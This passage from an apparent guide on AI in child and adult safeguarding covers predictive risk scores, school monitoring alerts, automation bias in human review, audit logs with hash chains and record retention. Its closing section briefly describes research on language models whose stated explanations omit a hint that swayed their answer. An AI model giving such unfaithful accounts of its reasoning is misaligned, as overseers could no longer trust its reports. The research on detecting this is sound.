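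These results are compatible with the Colorado trial. The English researchers tested whether predictions were accurate, while Grimon and Mills tested whether people made better decisions when they were given predictions. The Colorado tool would probably have failed the English test too, because fewer than half of the children with its highest score were expected to go into foster care.

Hackney Council in London abandoned a commercial system in 2019 because it did not produce the expected benefits. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) advised councils that recent evaluations had not shown such models to be effective at identifying risks to individual children. It also told them to avoid any tool that automatically refers high scorers for assessment "without a professional considering the evidence". Jenny Coles, then president of the Association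 of Directors of Children's Services, noted in 2020 that the trial had not tested whether machine learning could ever work, and thought it worth exploring further. Software now reads case notes far better than it did in 2020, so a new trial might produce different results, but a council would have to run one to find out.

### Alerts from school monitoring software

Monitoring software scans what pupils type, search for or store on school accounts and devices, and alerts staff to possible signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. This is simpler than predicting removal. The main difficulty is that few pupils are in serious danger at any one time.

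Take a school of 1,000 pupils in which ten are at risk. The software flags 90% of those ten and only 5% of the other 990:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) receives about 59 alerts from this software, of which nine are real, so the chance that a flagged pupil is at risk is about 15%. The supplier could still truthfully describe the software as 90% sensitive, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the supplier cut the false alarm rate to 1%, there would be about ten false alerts and nearly half the flags would be correct. If only one pupil in the school were at risk, the original software would still raise about 50 false alerts and at most one real one.

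Real schools can have a higher share of useful alerts than this. In Lawrence, Kansas, software called Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity, and the students had to show staff their backups to prove it wrong. Officials considered about a third of the alerts to be real issues, but nobody could count the pupils the software had missed.

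Suppliers do not publish their false alarm rates, and most schools do not count false alarms. Gaggle has told schools that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the company designed the measure itself. A 2023 report from the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, according to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. One of the RAND researchers added that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

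Supporters still have a reasonable case. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school might accept 50 wasted conversations to prevent one death. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed, which sells a similar product, says it helps understaffed schools act early instead of punishing pupils later.

Whether 50 false alerts are tolerable depends on what happens to those pupils. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke to friends who had been teasing her, and Gaggle flagged it. The police arrested her that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as the company intended, and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary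 hospitalisations. Accurate alerts can also cause harm. In Vancouver, Washington, records show that the software may have revealed to school staff that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or questioning their gender.

The Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with another monitoring product in 2025 (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software*, 2025). The superintendent had earlier admitted that poor training left staff unprepared for the number of alerts.

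### Following, overriding and dismissing

A supervisor who closes a referral with a score of 19 has made a safeguarding decision and needs reasons for it. For example, the score might reflect referrals from the mother's own childhood, and the only new concern might be a missing winter coat, which the school has since replaced. A supervisor who investigates because the score is 19 also needs reasons beyond the score. A parent who hears only that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk" does not learn what she is supposed to have done, and in England a score alone would be a doubtful basis for reasonable cause to suspect that her child is suffering significant harm.

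Following a low score may be the hardest choice to defend. Suppose the bruised boy's score is 3 and the supervisor closes the referral for that reason. If the tool works like the one in Colorado, it calculated the score without using the bruise, which was the fact she had to assess.

Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring referrals, a sensible precaution against missed harm. But this made agreeing with a high score easier than disagreeing, and fear of blame and automation bias also encourage agreement. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking supervisors to write a sentence explaining their decision, whichever way they decide.

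The volume of alerts makes it harder to give good reasons for each decision. A DSL who dismissed all 59 alerts unread would be right about 50 of them, and might think experience had proved her right until one of the other nine pupils came to harm. She does not need to treat all 59 as emergencies either. Reading the flagged words in context takes a minute and barely intrudes on the pupil, so even a 15% chance of real danger easily justifies it. A quiet conversation with the pupil needs slightly stronger grounds, and calling the police on the alert alone would be very hard to defend. If the flagged text is a homework essay, "read in full, assignment on *Romeo and Juliet*, no other concerns on file" would be an adequate reason for closing the alert, provided she had checked the file.

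The tenth pupil never triggers an alert, perhaps because she writes about her plans only on her own phone. A teacher who sees that she has stopped eating lunch should still report it. If the DSL set that report aside because the software had found nothing, they could not defend the decision.

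## How well human review catches AI errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software instead of checking for oneself. A designated safeguarding lead shows it when she sets aside a teacher's worry because the monitoring software raised no alert, as does a supervisor who closes a referral because of a wrongly low score. Nearly every use of AI in safeguarding relies on people resisting it. For example, social workers are supposed to correct AI-generated drafts, and caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) are supposed to read the evidence behind AI-generated summaries.

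Anchoring is a subtler problem, in which a first figure or impression pulls later judgements towards it, even when someone goes on to examine the evidence herself. A supervisor who would have put the risk to a boy at 30% might settle on 15% after seeing a low score. She has not simply accepted the score, and her written reasons may look entirely independent of it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after they saw the AI's figure. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled experts more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

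### Why missing facts are hard to catch

Omissions are harder to check for than false statements. If a draft note mentions suicidal thoughts, the social worker can compare that sentence with her memory or the recording. To notice that the draft leaves out a burn, she has to work out for herself what the note should contain and then look for each item, which is most of the work the software was meant to save. *OmitEHR* (2026), about AI summaries of hospital records, also notes that a reviewer looking for omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. It cites an evaluation in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five invented statements in 147 summaries.

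People may not be much better at catching false statements than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI drafts with planted errors caught omissions about as often as outright errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. More encouragingly, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human editing cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

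The effort of checking probably explains some of this variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A reviewer can follow a citation to page 12 in seconds, but may need hours to check that the AI left out nothing important from a 180-page file.

### Green's critique of human oversight

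Many governments respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on the subject. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most government algorithms, because an official already makes the final decision. Officials with discretion often use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, often to detain people the tool had recommended releasing.

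The usual measures for making human involvement meaningful did little better. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persisted after training and instructions to verify the output. Green also described a dilemma in a Wisconsin ruling that let judges consult risk scores but not rely on them to determine a sentence. There is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to affect the result, but if it is allowed to, their discretion is not the protection the court claimed.

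Green also objected that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor tool and blame its staff afterwards, making them a "moral crumple zone". After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", not the software, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wanted agencies to publish a written case for using an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

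Much of Green's evidence concerned older prediction tools, and he acknowledged that screeners in Allegheny County had overridden many wrong scores. The Colorado trial is another exception. Grimon and Mills think it may have been crucial that workers there had information the model lacked and discussed each referral as a group. A lone caseworker reading a summary of a file has neither advantage. Human review can therefore work, but Green was right that an agency should have to show that its own review works.

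### Experiments with doctors

Most of the good recent experiments tested doctors, whose answers to written cases researchers can mark. Training did not fully protect them from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

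For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%. Only half of the first group's cases came with faulty suggestions, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the difference in averages. Every doctor had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

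Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

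Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The researchers also looked at the 48 occasions when a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support in a source. But the DBS tool also gives a citation for each point, and a caseworker who finds that they are all correct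 may trust the summary more than she should, because the citations don't lead her to pages the summary left out.

Doctors in ordinary practice may lean on AI less than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. The researchers found no detectable difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatments recorded, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. However, the doctors also had the patient in front of them, whereas a DBS caseworker at triage has only a file.

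### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch a missing fact only if she has the source material, enough time to read it, the competence to recognise what matters and the authority to disagree. The DBS seems to provide the source material and the authority, since its caseworkers have the original evidence, must review it under DBS rules, and make the decision themselves.

Caseworkers are likely to be competent enough to catch the tool's errors for now. In its initial case assessment, the Disclosure and Barring Service considers whether there is evidence that someone has engaged in "relevant conduct" or poses a risk of harm, and whether they have worked or might work with children or vulnerable adults. Caseworkers who did the job before the tool arrived learned to find such evidence in raw files. Recruits who have always started from a summary may not learn to see why a detail such as a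 locked storeroom matters.

Time is the most doubtful requirement for effective review. The DBS's 1,200 cases a month come to about 75 for each of its 16 caseworkers. DBS contracts are for 37 hours a week, excluding breaks, according to *Members' Briefings* (2026) from the DBS branch of PCS, the civil service union. That leaves caseworkers about two hours per case if they do nothing else. At a minute a page, a 60-page file takes one hour to read and a 180-page file takes three. A caseworker could read the shorter file properly and still have time to think, but would have to take time from other cases to read the longer one. Relying on a summary is more tempting with a longer file, and the summary can also leave more out.

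The way managers measure work can shrink this time further. PCS DBS Branch also describes a tool that measures staff output in 20-minute intervals in another department, which handles applications. The union fears it will push people to work faster than is safe. If managers judged triage that way, the caseworkers who relied most on the summaries would look the most productive.

### How many errors get through

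The number of bad summaries that slip past reviewers each month is

uncaught = N × r × (1 − c),

where N is the number of cases, r the share of summaries that omit a decisive fact and c the share of those omissions that reviewers catch. At an invented failure rate of 2%, or 24 bad summaries a month, reviewers who caught 60% would find about 14 and let about ten through. If reviewers caught only 30%, roughly the rate in the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, about 17 would pass.

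Each caseworker in this example receives an average of 1.5 bad summaries a month and notices about one of them. As far as she can tell, reading the whole file added nothing in her other 74 cases. She could correctly conclude that the summaries are nearly always fine and then start skimming the files, which would lower c.

The DBS could estimate r, the rate of serious omissions, by checking a random sample of summaries against the full files. The chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain no serious omission is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 summaries, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if checkers read 300 files and find no serious omission, the DBS can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but 1% of 1,200 monthly referrals is still 12 cases. When a sample contains no serious omissions, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one summary a month omits a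 decisive fact, the DBS would therefore need about 3,600 clean results in a row, which is every referral for three months.

This calculation assumes the checkers never miss anything. If they notice only 60% of serious omissions, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.7%, or 20 cases a month. Checkers should therefore read the file before the summary and list the decisive facts, so they know what to look for.

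### Designing a better review

Reading a modest random sample of files in full is feasible. Thirty files a month at three hours each would take 90 hours, a little over half of one caseworker's time, and would produce a sample of 300 in ten months. The DBS could learn more from the same hours by sampling long files and cases closed at triage more heavily, provided it corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

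People could also form a view before they see the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the best direct test with doctors found that it made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's analysis first. In that test, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first.

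That result makes sense if the AI was usually right, since doctors who relied on it would usually benefit. Judging first mainly protects against the AI's mistakes, which an average score can hide. Judging first is also easier to arrange for a risk score than for a summary, because a caseworker who reads 180 pages before opening the summary saves no time. A reasonable compromise would be for her to read the employer's account and any witness statements, and write down her main concern, before opening the summary.

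Planting errors would measure the catch rate, c, directly. A manager could take fabricated cases, remove a decisive fact from each summary and add them to the ordinary queue. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If caseworkers noticed 24 of 40 planted omissions, the catch rate would be about 60%, with a margin of error of 15 points either way. With 16 caseworkers, each would see only two or three omissions, far too few to judge anyone individually. Managers should explain this in advance, or staff will reasonably treat the exercise as a trap.

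Tracking how often staff disagree with the AI is easier but much less informative. A rate of zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate might mean that staff are correcting errors or introducing them. In the tumour cell experiment, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 12% of assessments, and most of the switches were for the worse. In the dermatology experiment, 18% of answers changed between right and wrong, and more than four fifths of these changes were improvements. A manager who saw only the 12% and the 18% could not have told which group the AI was helping. Staff can also meet a target for disagreement by changing trivial details, so someone needs to check a sample of disagreements to see who was right.

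AI models also have difficulty detecting omissions, which limits the value of using a second model to check the first one's summaries. Fox and colleagues introduced a single error or omission into medical notes and asked AI reviewers to score each flawed note and its original. The reviewers scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed; chance would give 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap in a different task, where models caught 71–86% of wrongly added items but only 10–15% of wrongly removed ones.

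Models did better when they first listed the facts in the source, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of good ones. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, reports that it caught 58.9% of the most serious omissions, but still concludes that finding such failures is mainly a human reviewer's job.

If the DBS got the same results, this version would flag nine of the 24 bad summaries each month, along with 73 good ones, and would give only a score for each. A slower version would flag six bad summaries and about 32 good ones, but would name the fact that might be missing. The slower version might be more useful to a busy caseworker, because she would know what to look for. Both versions would miss most of the bad summaries, so neither would be a reason to stop reading files.

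AI may be safer when used to check human work. A caseworker would read the file and record a provisional decision, and the software would then search for evidence against it. If the software missed relevant evidence, she would be no worse off than if she had worked alone. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

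However, the software should analyse the file before it sees her decision, because models can also anchor on an answer they have seen. When the AI had seen the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. This arrangement saves no reading time, so an agency might reserve it for decisions that nobody else is likely to revisit, such as closing a case.

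### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Human review can also make results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors scored 15.9% on a subset of them. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better.

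Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c,

so review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. If the model is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 60% of its mistakes, she does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about 7% of its correct answers. If the model is right 98% of the time, she must spoil fewer than about 1.2%. As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

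This argument is sound where someone has measured all three numbers on the work in question. A written medical case gives the doctor and the model the same complete set of facts, and an expert can mark the answer. But a supervisor deciding whether to investigate a bruise can phone the school and learn something that isn't in the file, and afterwards there is often no agreed right answer to measure her or the model against. Such knowledge may be why the Colorado teams seemed to do better than their algorithm would have alone. The argument applies more easily to narrow tasks, such as listing every injury in a file, where an agency can establish the right answer.

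If measurements showed that staff edits made a tool's injury lists worse, the agency should stop asking staff to edit every list and use the time to read randomly chosen files in full. The caseworker would still have to explain what she decided to do about the injuries, but not why she hadn't checked each entry. The manager who told her to rely on the lists would have to justify that instruction with the measured error rates, and act when they rose.

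Making the software more accurate would not give a council the legal power to leave a safeguarding decision to it, or give a parent someone to argue with. An employer also cannot settle who is responsible by adding a reviewer's name to the file. If tests show that careful reviewers still miss 40% of decisive omissions, a manager who relies on their review has chosen to accept those misses and should answer for that choice when one of them leaves a child in danger.

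## The written record and the audit trail

A manager or supervisor may have to answer for a decision years later, when colleagues have left and the software has changed. Their explanation will then depend heavily on the audit trail, the records that let someone else reconstruct who made the decision, when and why, and what they knew at the time.

### What a stranger needs to find

One way to test a file is to give it to a competent social worker who does not know the case and cannot contact anyone involved. The social worker should be able to find what the decision-maker knew and where each fact came from, what they did not know, which options they rejected, what the child or adult wanted, who disagreed, and who made the decision, when and why.

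Some official forms and procedures specify what a decision record should contain. One council's *Defensible Decision-Making Template* (2025), for high-risk choices such as placing a child in an unregistered home, requires managers to record which alternatives they considered and how they balanced the child's wishes against the risks. It also requires a review date and the signatures of named senior managers. *Record Keeping* (2025), a chapter of adult safeguarding procedures, also calls for differences of professional opinion, feedback from the adult, and a clear rationale even for decisions to take no action.

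Gaps in what people know are easy to overlook because nothing in the file draws attention to them. Research in Practice's *Defensible decision-making in children's social care* includes an exercise by Jane Wonnacott in which a social worker sorts what she has heard into evidence, ambiguous information and assumptions, and identifies what is missing. Information counts as evidence only if more than one source confirms it, so a neighbour's remark that a mother has a new boyfriend would count as ambiguous. The social worker then considers whether filling each gap could change the decision. If so, she needs to fill it or explain why she decided without doing so.

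Vague wording can hide facts. *Case recording in child protection* (O'Keefe, 2024) cites an analysis of 38 reviews of serious cases, in which one practitioner had described a home smeared with dog faeces as "grubby". Camden Council's *Ways of writing* (2023) tells social workers to quote people's exact words where they can, and to make clear what is fact, opinion or professional judgement.

### Why timing matters

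A record made at the time shows what someone thought before they knew how the case would end. Someone who writes up their decision to close a case after a child has been hurt may honestly misremember how worried they were, as Fischhoff's experiments suggest, and they also have a reason to make the decision look better.

Courts are also wary of reasons given after a decision. In R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov (1996), the council refused a family housing for one reason, and an officer then gave the court a different one. The Court of Appeal held that judges may accept later evidence that clarifies a decision, but should be very cautious about evidence that replaces its reasons. The council in that case had a legal duty to give reasons with its decision. Having no proper record can be even worse, as the Haringey case showed.

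Social workers often have to write their notes at the start or end of the working day, and in an emergency they should see the child before they write. A late note is still useful if it gives the time of the event and the time of writing. If someone finds a mistake, they should add a dated correction and keep the original, because the original shows what people believed when they acted.

### One decision, recorded twice

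In an invented case, a primary school refers nine-year-old Amy, who has told her teacher that she puts her little brother to bed when their mother is at work. The supervisor decides against a section 47 enquiry for now and offers the family an assessment under section 17. She could record it like this:

> Referral from school re home alone. Checks completed. Mum spoken to, was appropriate. Discussed in team. Threshold for s47 not met. Offer assessment.

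Or like this:

> 6 October 2026, 14.20. Decision by R. Shah, practice supervisor. Amy (9) told her teacher yesterday, "I put Leo to bed when Mum's at work." Leo is 4. Amy also said she doesn't mind, but gets scared "when the buzzer goes". The school says both children attend well and arrive clean and fed. We had one earlier referral about the children being alone, in March 2024, and closed it when their mother found a childminder. The current care arrangement is unclear. Their mother told me at 11.30 that her sister sits with them and was late "one night", but Amy did not mention an aunt. Nobody has asked Amy how often this happens, or spoken to the aunt. I have not rung the GP because their mother has not agreed to that, and I do not think the risk justifies doing it without her consent. Ms Cole, the school's DSL, sees a pattern and wants a strategy discussion today. I rejected that because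 we have no report of injury and their mother is cooperating. I also rejected closing the referral, because this is the second report of the same problem. We will carry out a section 17 assessment with their mother's consent. J. Ellis will see Amy at school tomorrow and ring the aunt. I will review this at 16.00 tomorrow, before their mother's next night shift on Thursday. If the children are often alone, or the aunt does not confirm the arrangement, I will call a strategy discussion.

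The decision is the same in both records and may have been reasonable, but the first doesn't show who did the checks or whether they found the 2024 referral. It describes the mother's manner as "appropriate" but leaves out what she said. It also omits Amy's words and the name of the person who made the decision. If Leo were hurt on Thursday, a reviewer could only guess what the supervisor had known.

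The second record gives the reviewer enough information to disagree with Shah. They might conclude that Cole was right, or that someone should have rung the aunt that afternoon. A defensive writer would probably have left out Cole's objection and the unanswered questions, but the reviewer needs both to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

The second record takes longer to write, and Research in Practice says over-recording already takes up too much of social workers' time. Shah could save some of that time by linking to the referral instead of retelling it.

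### What supervision records left out

The first version resembles many real records. In *How is supervision recorded in child and family social work?*, Wilkins (2017) analysed 244 written records of supervision meetings between managers and social workers in an inner London council over four months in late 2015. Most summarised what people had said and done, then listed actions such as arranging a meeting or visiting the family. The records usually did not give reasons for the actions.

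Wilkins coded 50 of the records in more detail and found analysis in only a quarter of them. Managers rarely recorded more than one possible explanation for what was happening in a family. Just over one in ten references to children included the child's views. Across the full set, mothers came up about four times as often as fathers.

One record concerned a teenager called Peter, whose case the council had decided to close. His mother had reported that he wanted to kill himself, while his college tutor said he was doing well. The social worker planned to visit, but then heard that he had collapsed and gone to hospital. The record included a reason for closing the case, but no discussion of why the accounts differed and no stated purpose for the visit.

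Inspectors had rated this council "good", so the poor recording was not simply a sign of a failing service. Wilkins thought the managers cared deeply about the families, but concluded that they wrote the records mainly to show that they were overseeing the work. He had also watched the same managers in supervision and believed they often had not discussed how or why to do something, in which case a better form or a transcript of the meeting would not have supplied the missing explanation.

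The study covers one council more than ten years ago, and supervision notes are only part of a child's file, so it cannot show how often threshold decisions lack reasons today. A council could repeat the exercise with little effort by giving 50 recent decisions to staff from another team and asking them to write down why the supervisor made each one.

### Who reads the file

Managers usually start by auditing files. They can check whether staff met deadlines and completed the form, but they learn more by following one decision from the referral to what happened afterwards. Ofsted's *Inspecting local authority children's services* (2017), last updated in March 2026, suggests that councils use summaries of these audits in their annual self-evaluation. The self-evaluation should set out what leaders know about the quality of practice, how they know it and what they plan to do about it.

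According to Research in Practice, Ofsted's inspectors want to see whether a council's work helps children, and they often struggle to follow the sequence of decisions in written records. Although inspectors do not evaluate AI tools themselves, Ofsted (2025) says they may want to know how a council ensures that AI-generated summaries of child protection conferences are accurate. A council would find this hard to answer without an audit comparing some summaries with what people had said.

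In a practice review after a death or serious injury, reviewers check several agencies' files to see what each agency knew and whether it told the others. O'Keefe notes that inaccurate, minimal or missing records have been a recurring finding for many years.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman considers whether a council was at fault and whether the fault caused the person an injustice, as it explains in *Nottingham City Council (25 000 183)*, a decision about adult social care. Poor records can be part of the fault. In August 2026, *News from the Ombudsman* (2026) listed poor record keeping among the basic failures the ombudsman had found in end-of-life care.

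On judicial review, the court tests the reasons the council gave at the time, while a family court judge considering a care order needs to know who saw or heard what.

The last person to read a record may be the child it describes. English councils must generally keep the file of a child in care until that person's 75th birthday. According to O'Keefe, the MIRRA research project, which interviewed more than 80 care leavers, social workers and information professionals, found that people hoping to make sense of their lives were shocked by how different their "paper self" was from the person they knew. Ofsted might accept an entry such as "contact supervised, no issues", but a woman reading her file at 40 would want to know whether her father came and what they did together.

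Havering Council's *Recording Policy and Guidelines* quotes government guidance that good recording demonstrates staff accountability. That is a proper purpose, but Research in Practice warns that staff who write mainly for a future auditor can lose sight of the child's story. Writing as if the child will one day read the file helps to prevent this, and most of what the child would want to know would also help an inspector.

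### What to keep when someone uses AI

If AI helped produce the evidence for a decision, the audit trail also needs to show what the software received, what it produced and what people did with the result. Suppose Shah's council uses a tool to summarise the family's file, and the summary leaves out the 2024 referral. Shah finds it by reading the file herself. The log should contain:

| What to keep | Entry in Amy's case |
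|---|---|
| Source documents | The referral and the 46-page file as they stood at 10.05 |
| Model and version | The tool's release number and the exact model behind it |
| Instructions | The council's template and anything Shah typed |
| Raw output | The summary as Shah first saw it, without the 2024 referral |
| Human edits | The sentence Shah added about that referral, with the time |
| Acceptance | Shah's own login, not one the team shares |
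| Reasons | "Summary missed the 2024 referral on p. 31. I relied on the file." |

If the council kept only the edited summary, a reader would assume that the tool had found the referral. The council would lose evidence of an omission that might also affect other families. Keeping the raw output beside the final text also shows when a person added an error, and when a social worker caught nine mistakes but missed the tenth.

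The version number in the log lets a council trace which cases a software fault may have affected. If a supplier admits that one release failed to read scanned pages, the council can find every file that release summarised, perhaps 900 in 11 weeks, and recheck them, starting with those that supervisors closed. Without the log, it would have to recheck every case from that period or hope the fault had done no harm.

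When someone agrees with the software, a note such as "Read the whole file, summary accurate" gives an auditor much more to check than a tick in a box marked "reviewed".

Software can also log how long a document stayed open. If Shah had kept the 46-page file open for only 40 seconds, she could hardly have read it, but 40 minutes would not prove that she had. Managers might use these times to push staff to work faster, so a council should allow the times to be used only in audits and investigations.

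Most of this belongs in a separate log linked to the child's file, because Amy should not have to read through version numbers to find her own story. But the file should record that software summarised her family's history, because otherwise she would not know there was a log to ask for.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly change it after a child is hurt. An append-only log lets people add entries but not alter or delete earlier ones. An administrator with enough access might still bypass that restriction, so some systems also link the entries with hashes.

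A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. In a chained log, the formula uses each entry together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the formula. In a toy version, each entry is a number and the starting hash is 0. Each new hash is found by multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the entry and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

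1. The tool produces a summary, which the log stores as 5. The hash is 5.
2. Shah opens the original file, stored as 40. The calculation is 5 × 10 + 40, so the hash is 90.
3. Shah records her decision, stored as 20. The calculation is 90 × 10 + 20 = 920, which leaves a remainder of 47.
4. Months later, someone changes the second entry from 40 to 10.
5. An auditor recalculates the chain and gets 5, 60 and 38. The stored hashes are 5, 90 and 47, so the auditor knows that something changed at the second entry.

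Anyone could cheat this toy formula, because changing 40 to 137 leaves the hash at 90. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change the entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would look intact. To guard against this, the council can send the latest hash to an outside body, such as its external auditor, every night. The auditor learns nothing about any family from the hash, but if it received 47 and the council later produces a chain that gives 38 at that point, it will know that someone rewrote the chain. Changes made before the nightly hash goes out could still escape notice, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

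The hash chain can show that an entry changed, but the council needs a backup to recover the original text. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true. If Shah recorded a phone call that she never made, the chain would show only that the entry had not been altered since. Nor can it reveal a conversation that nobody logged, or a colleague using Shah's account.

A permanent log can be compatible with people's rights to have false information corrected and old information deleted. The council can add corrections as new entries. It can keep the personal text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. The council should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, or someone could work out a short entry such as "no concerns" by hashing likely phrases and comparing the results.

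### Audio and lost outputs

When a transcription tool drafts a note, the recording may be the only evidence of what was said that does not depend on the software or anyone's memory. If a mother denies saying that she left her children alone, someone can check the recording. Once the council deletes it, nobody can tell whether the tool transcribed her wrongly, the social worker introduced the mistake when editing, or the mother has changed her story.

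Keeping every recording would have serious drawbacks. A recording might include a child describing abuse, a neighbour who never agreed to be recorded and an hour of private family life. Data protection law does not allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than it needs. A large store of such recordings would also attract thieves, and families might say less if they knew that the council would keep the recordings for decades.

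The time limits for challenging a decision give some guidance on how long to keep recordings. A person must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest, and complain to the ombudsman within 12 months of learning of the problem. A council that deletes all audio after 30 days will often have destroyed it before a challenge arrives. As a compromise, the council could keep routine recordings until the social worker has checked the note and the family has had a fair chance to correct it. It could keep them longer where someone disputes the note, a section 47 enquiry begins or an auditor has selected the case. It should also suspend deletion as soon as it expects a court case.

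Running the software again is not a reliable way to recover the original output. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different summaries. Engineers can turn off most of this randomness, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations may still change the result. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model. Even the same model could give a different answer if someone has since added a document to the file.

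Repeating a run can still help the council investigate an error, but only the saved output shows what Shah saw. If the council runs Amy's file through the same version 20 times and seven summaries leave out the 2024 referral, the omission is a recurring error.

### Why a model's explanation is not a reason

Many language models can explain their answers, and a council might be tempted to file the explanation as the reasons for its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. To test this, they often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as a user's opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

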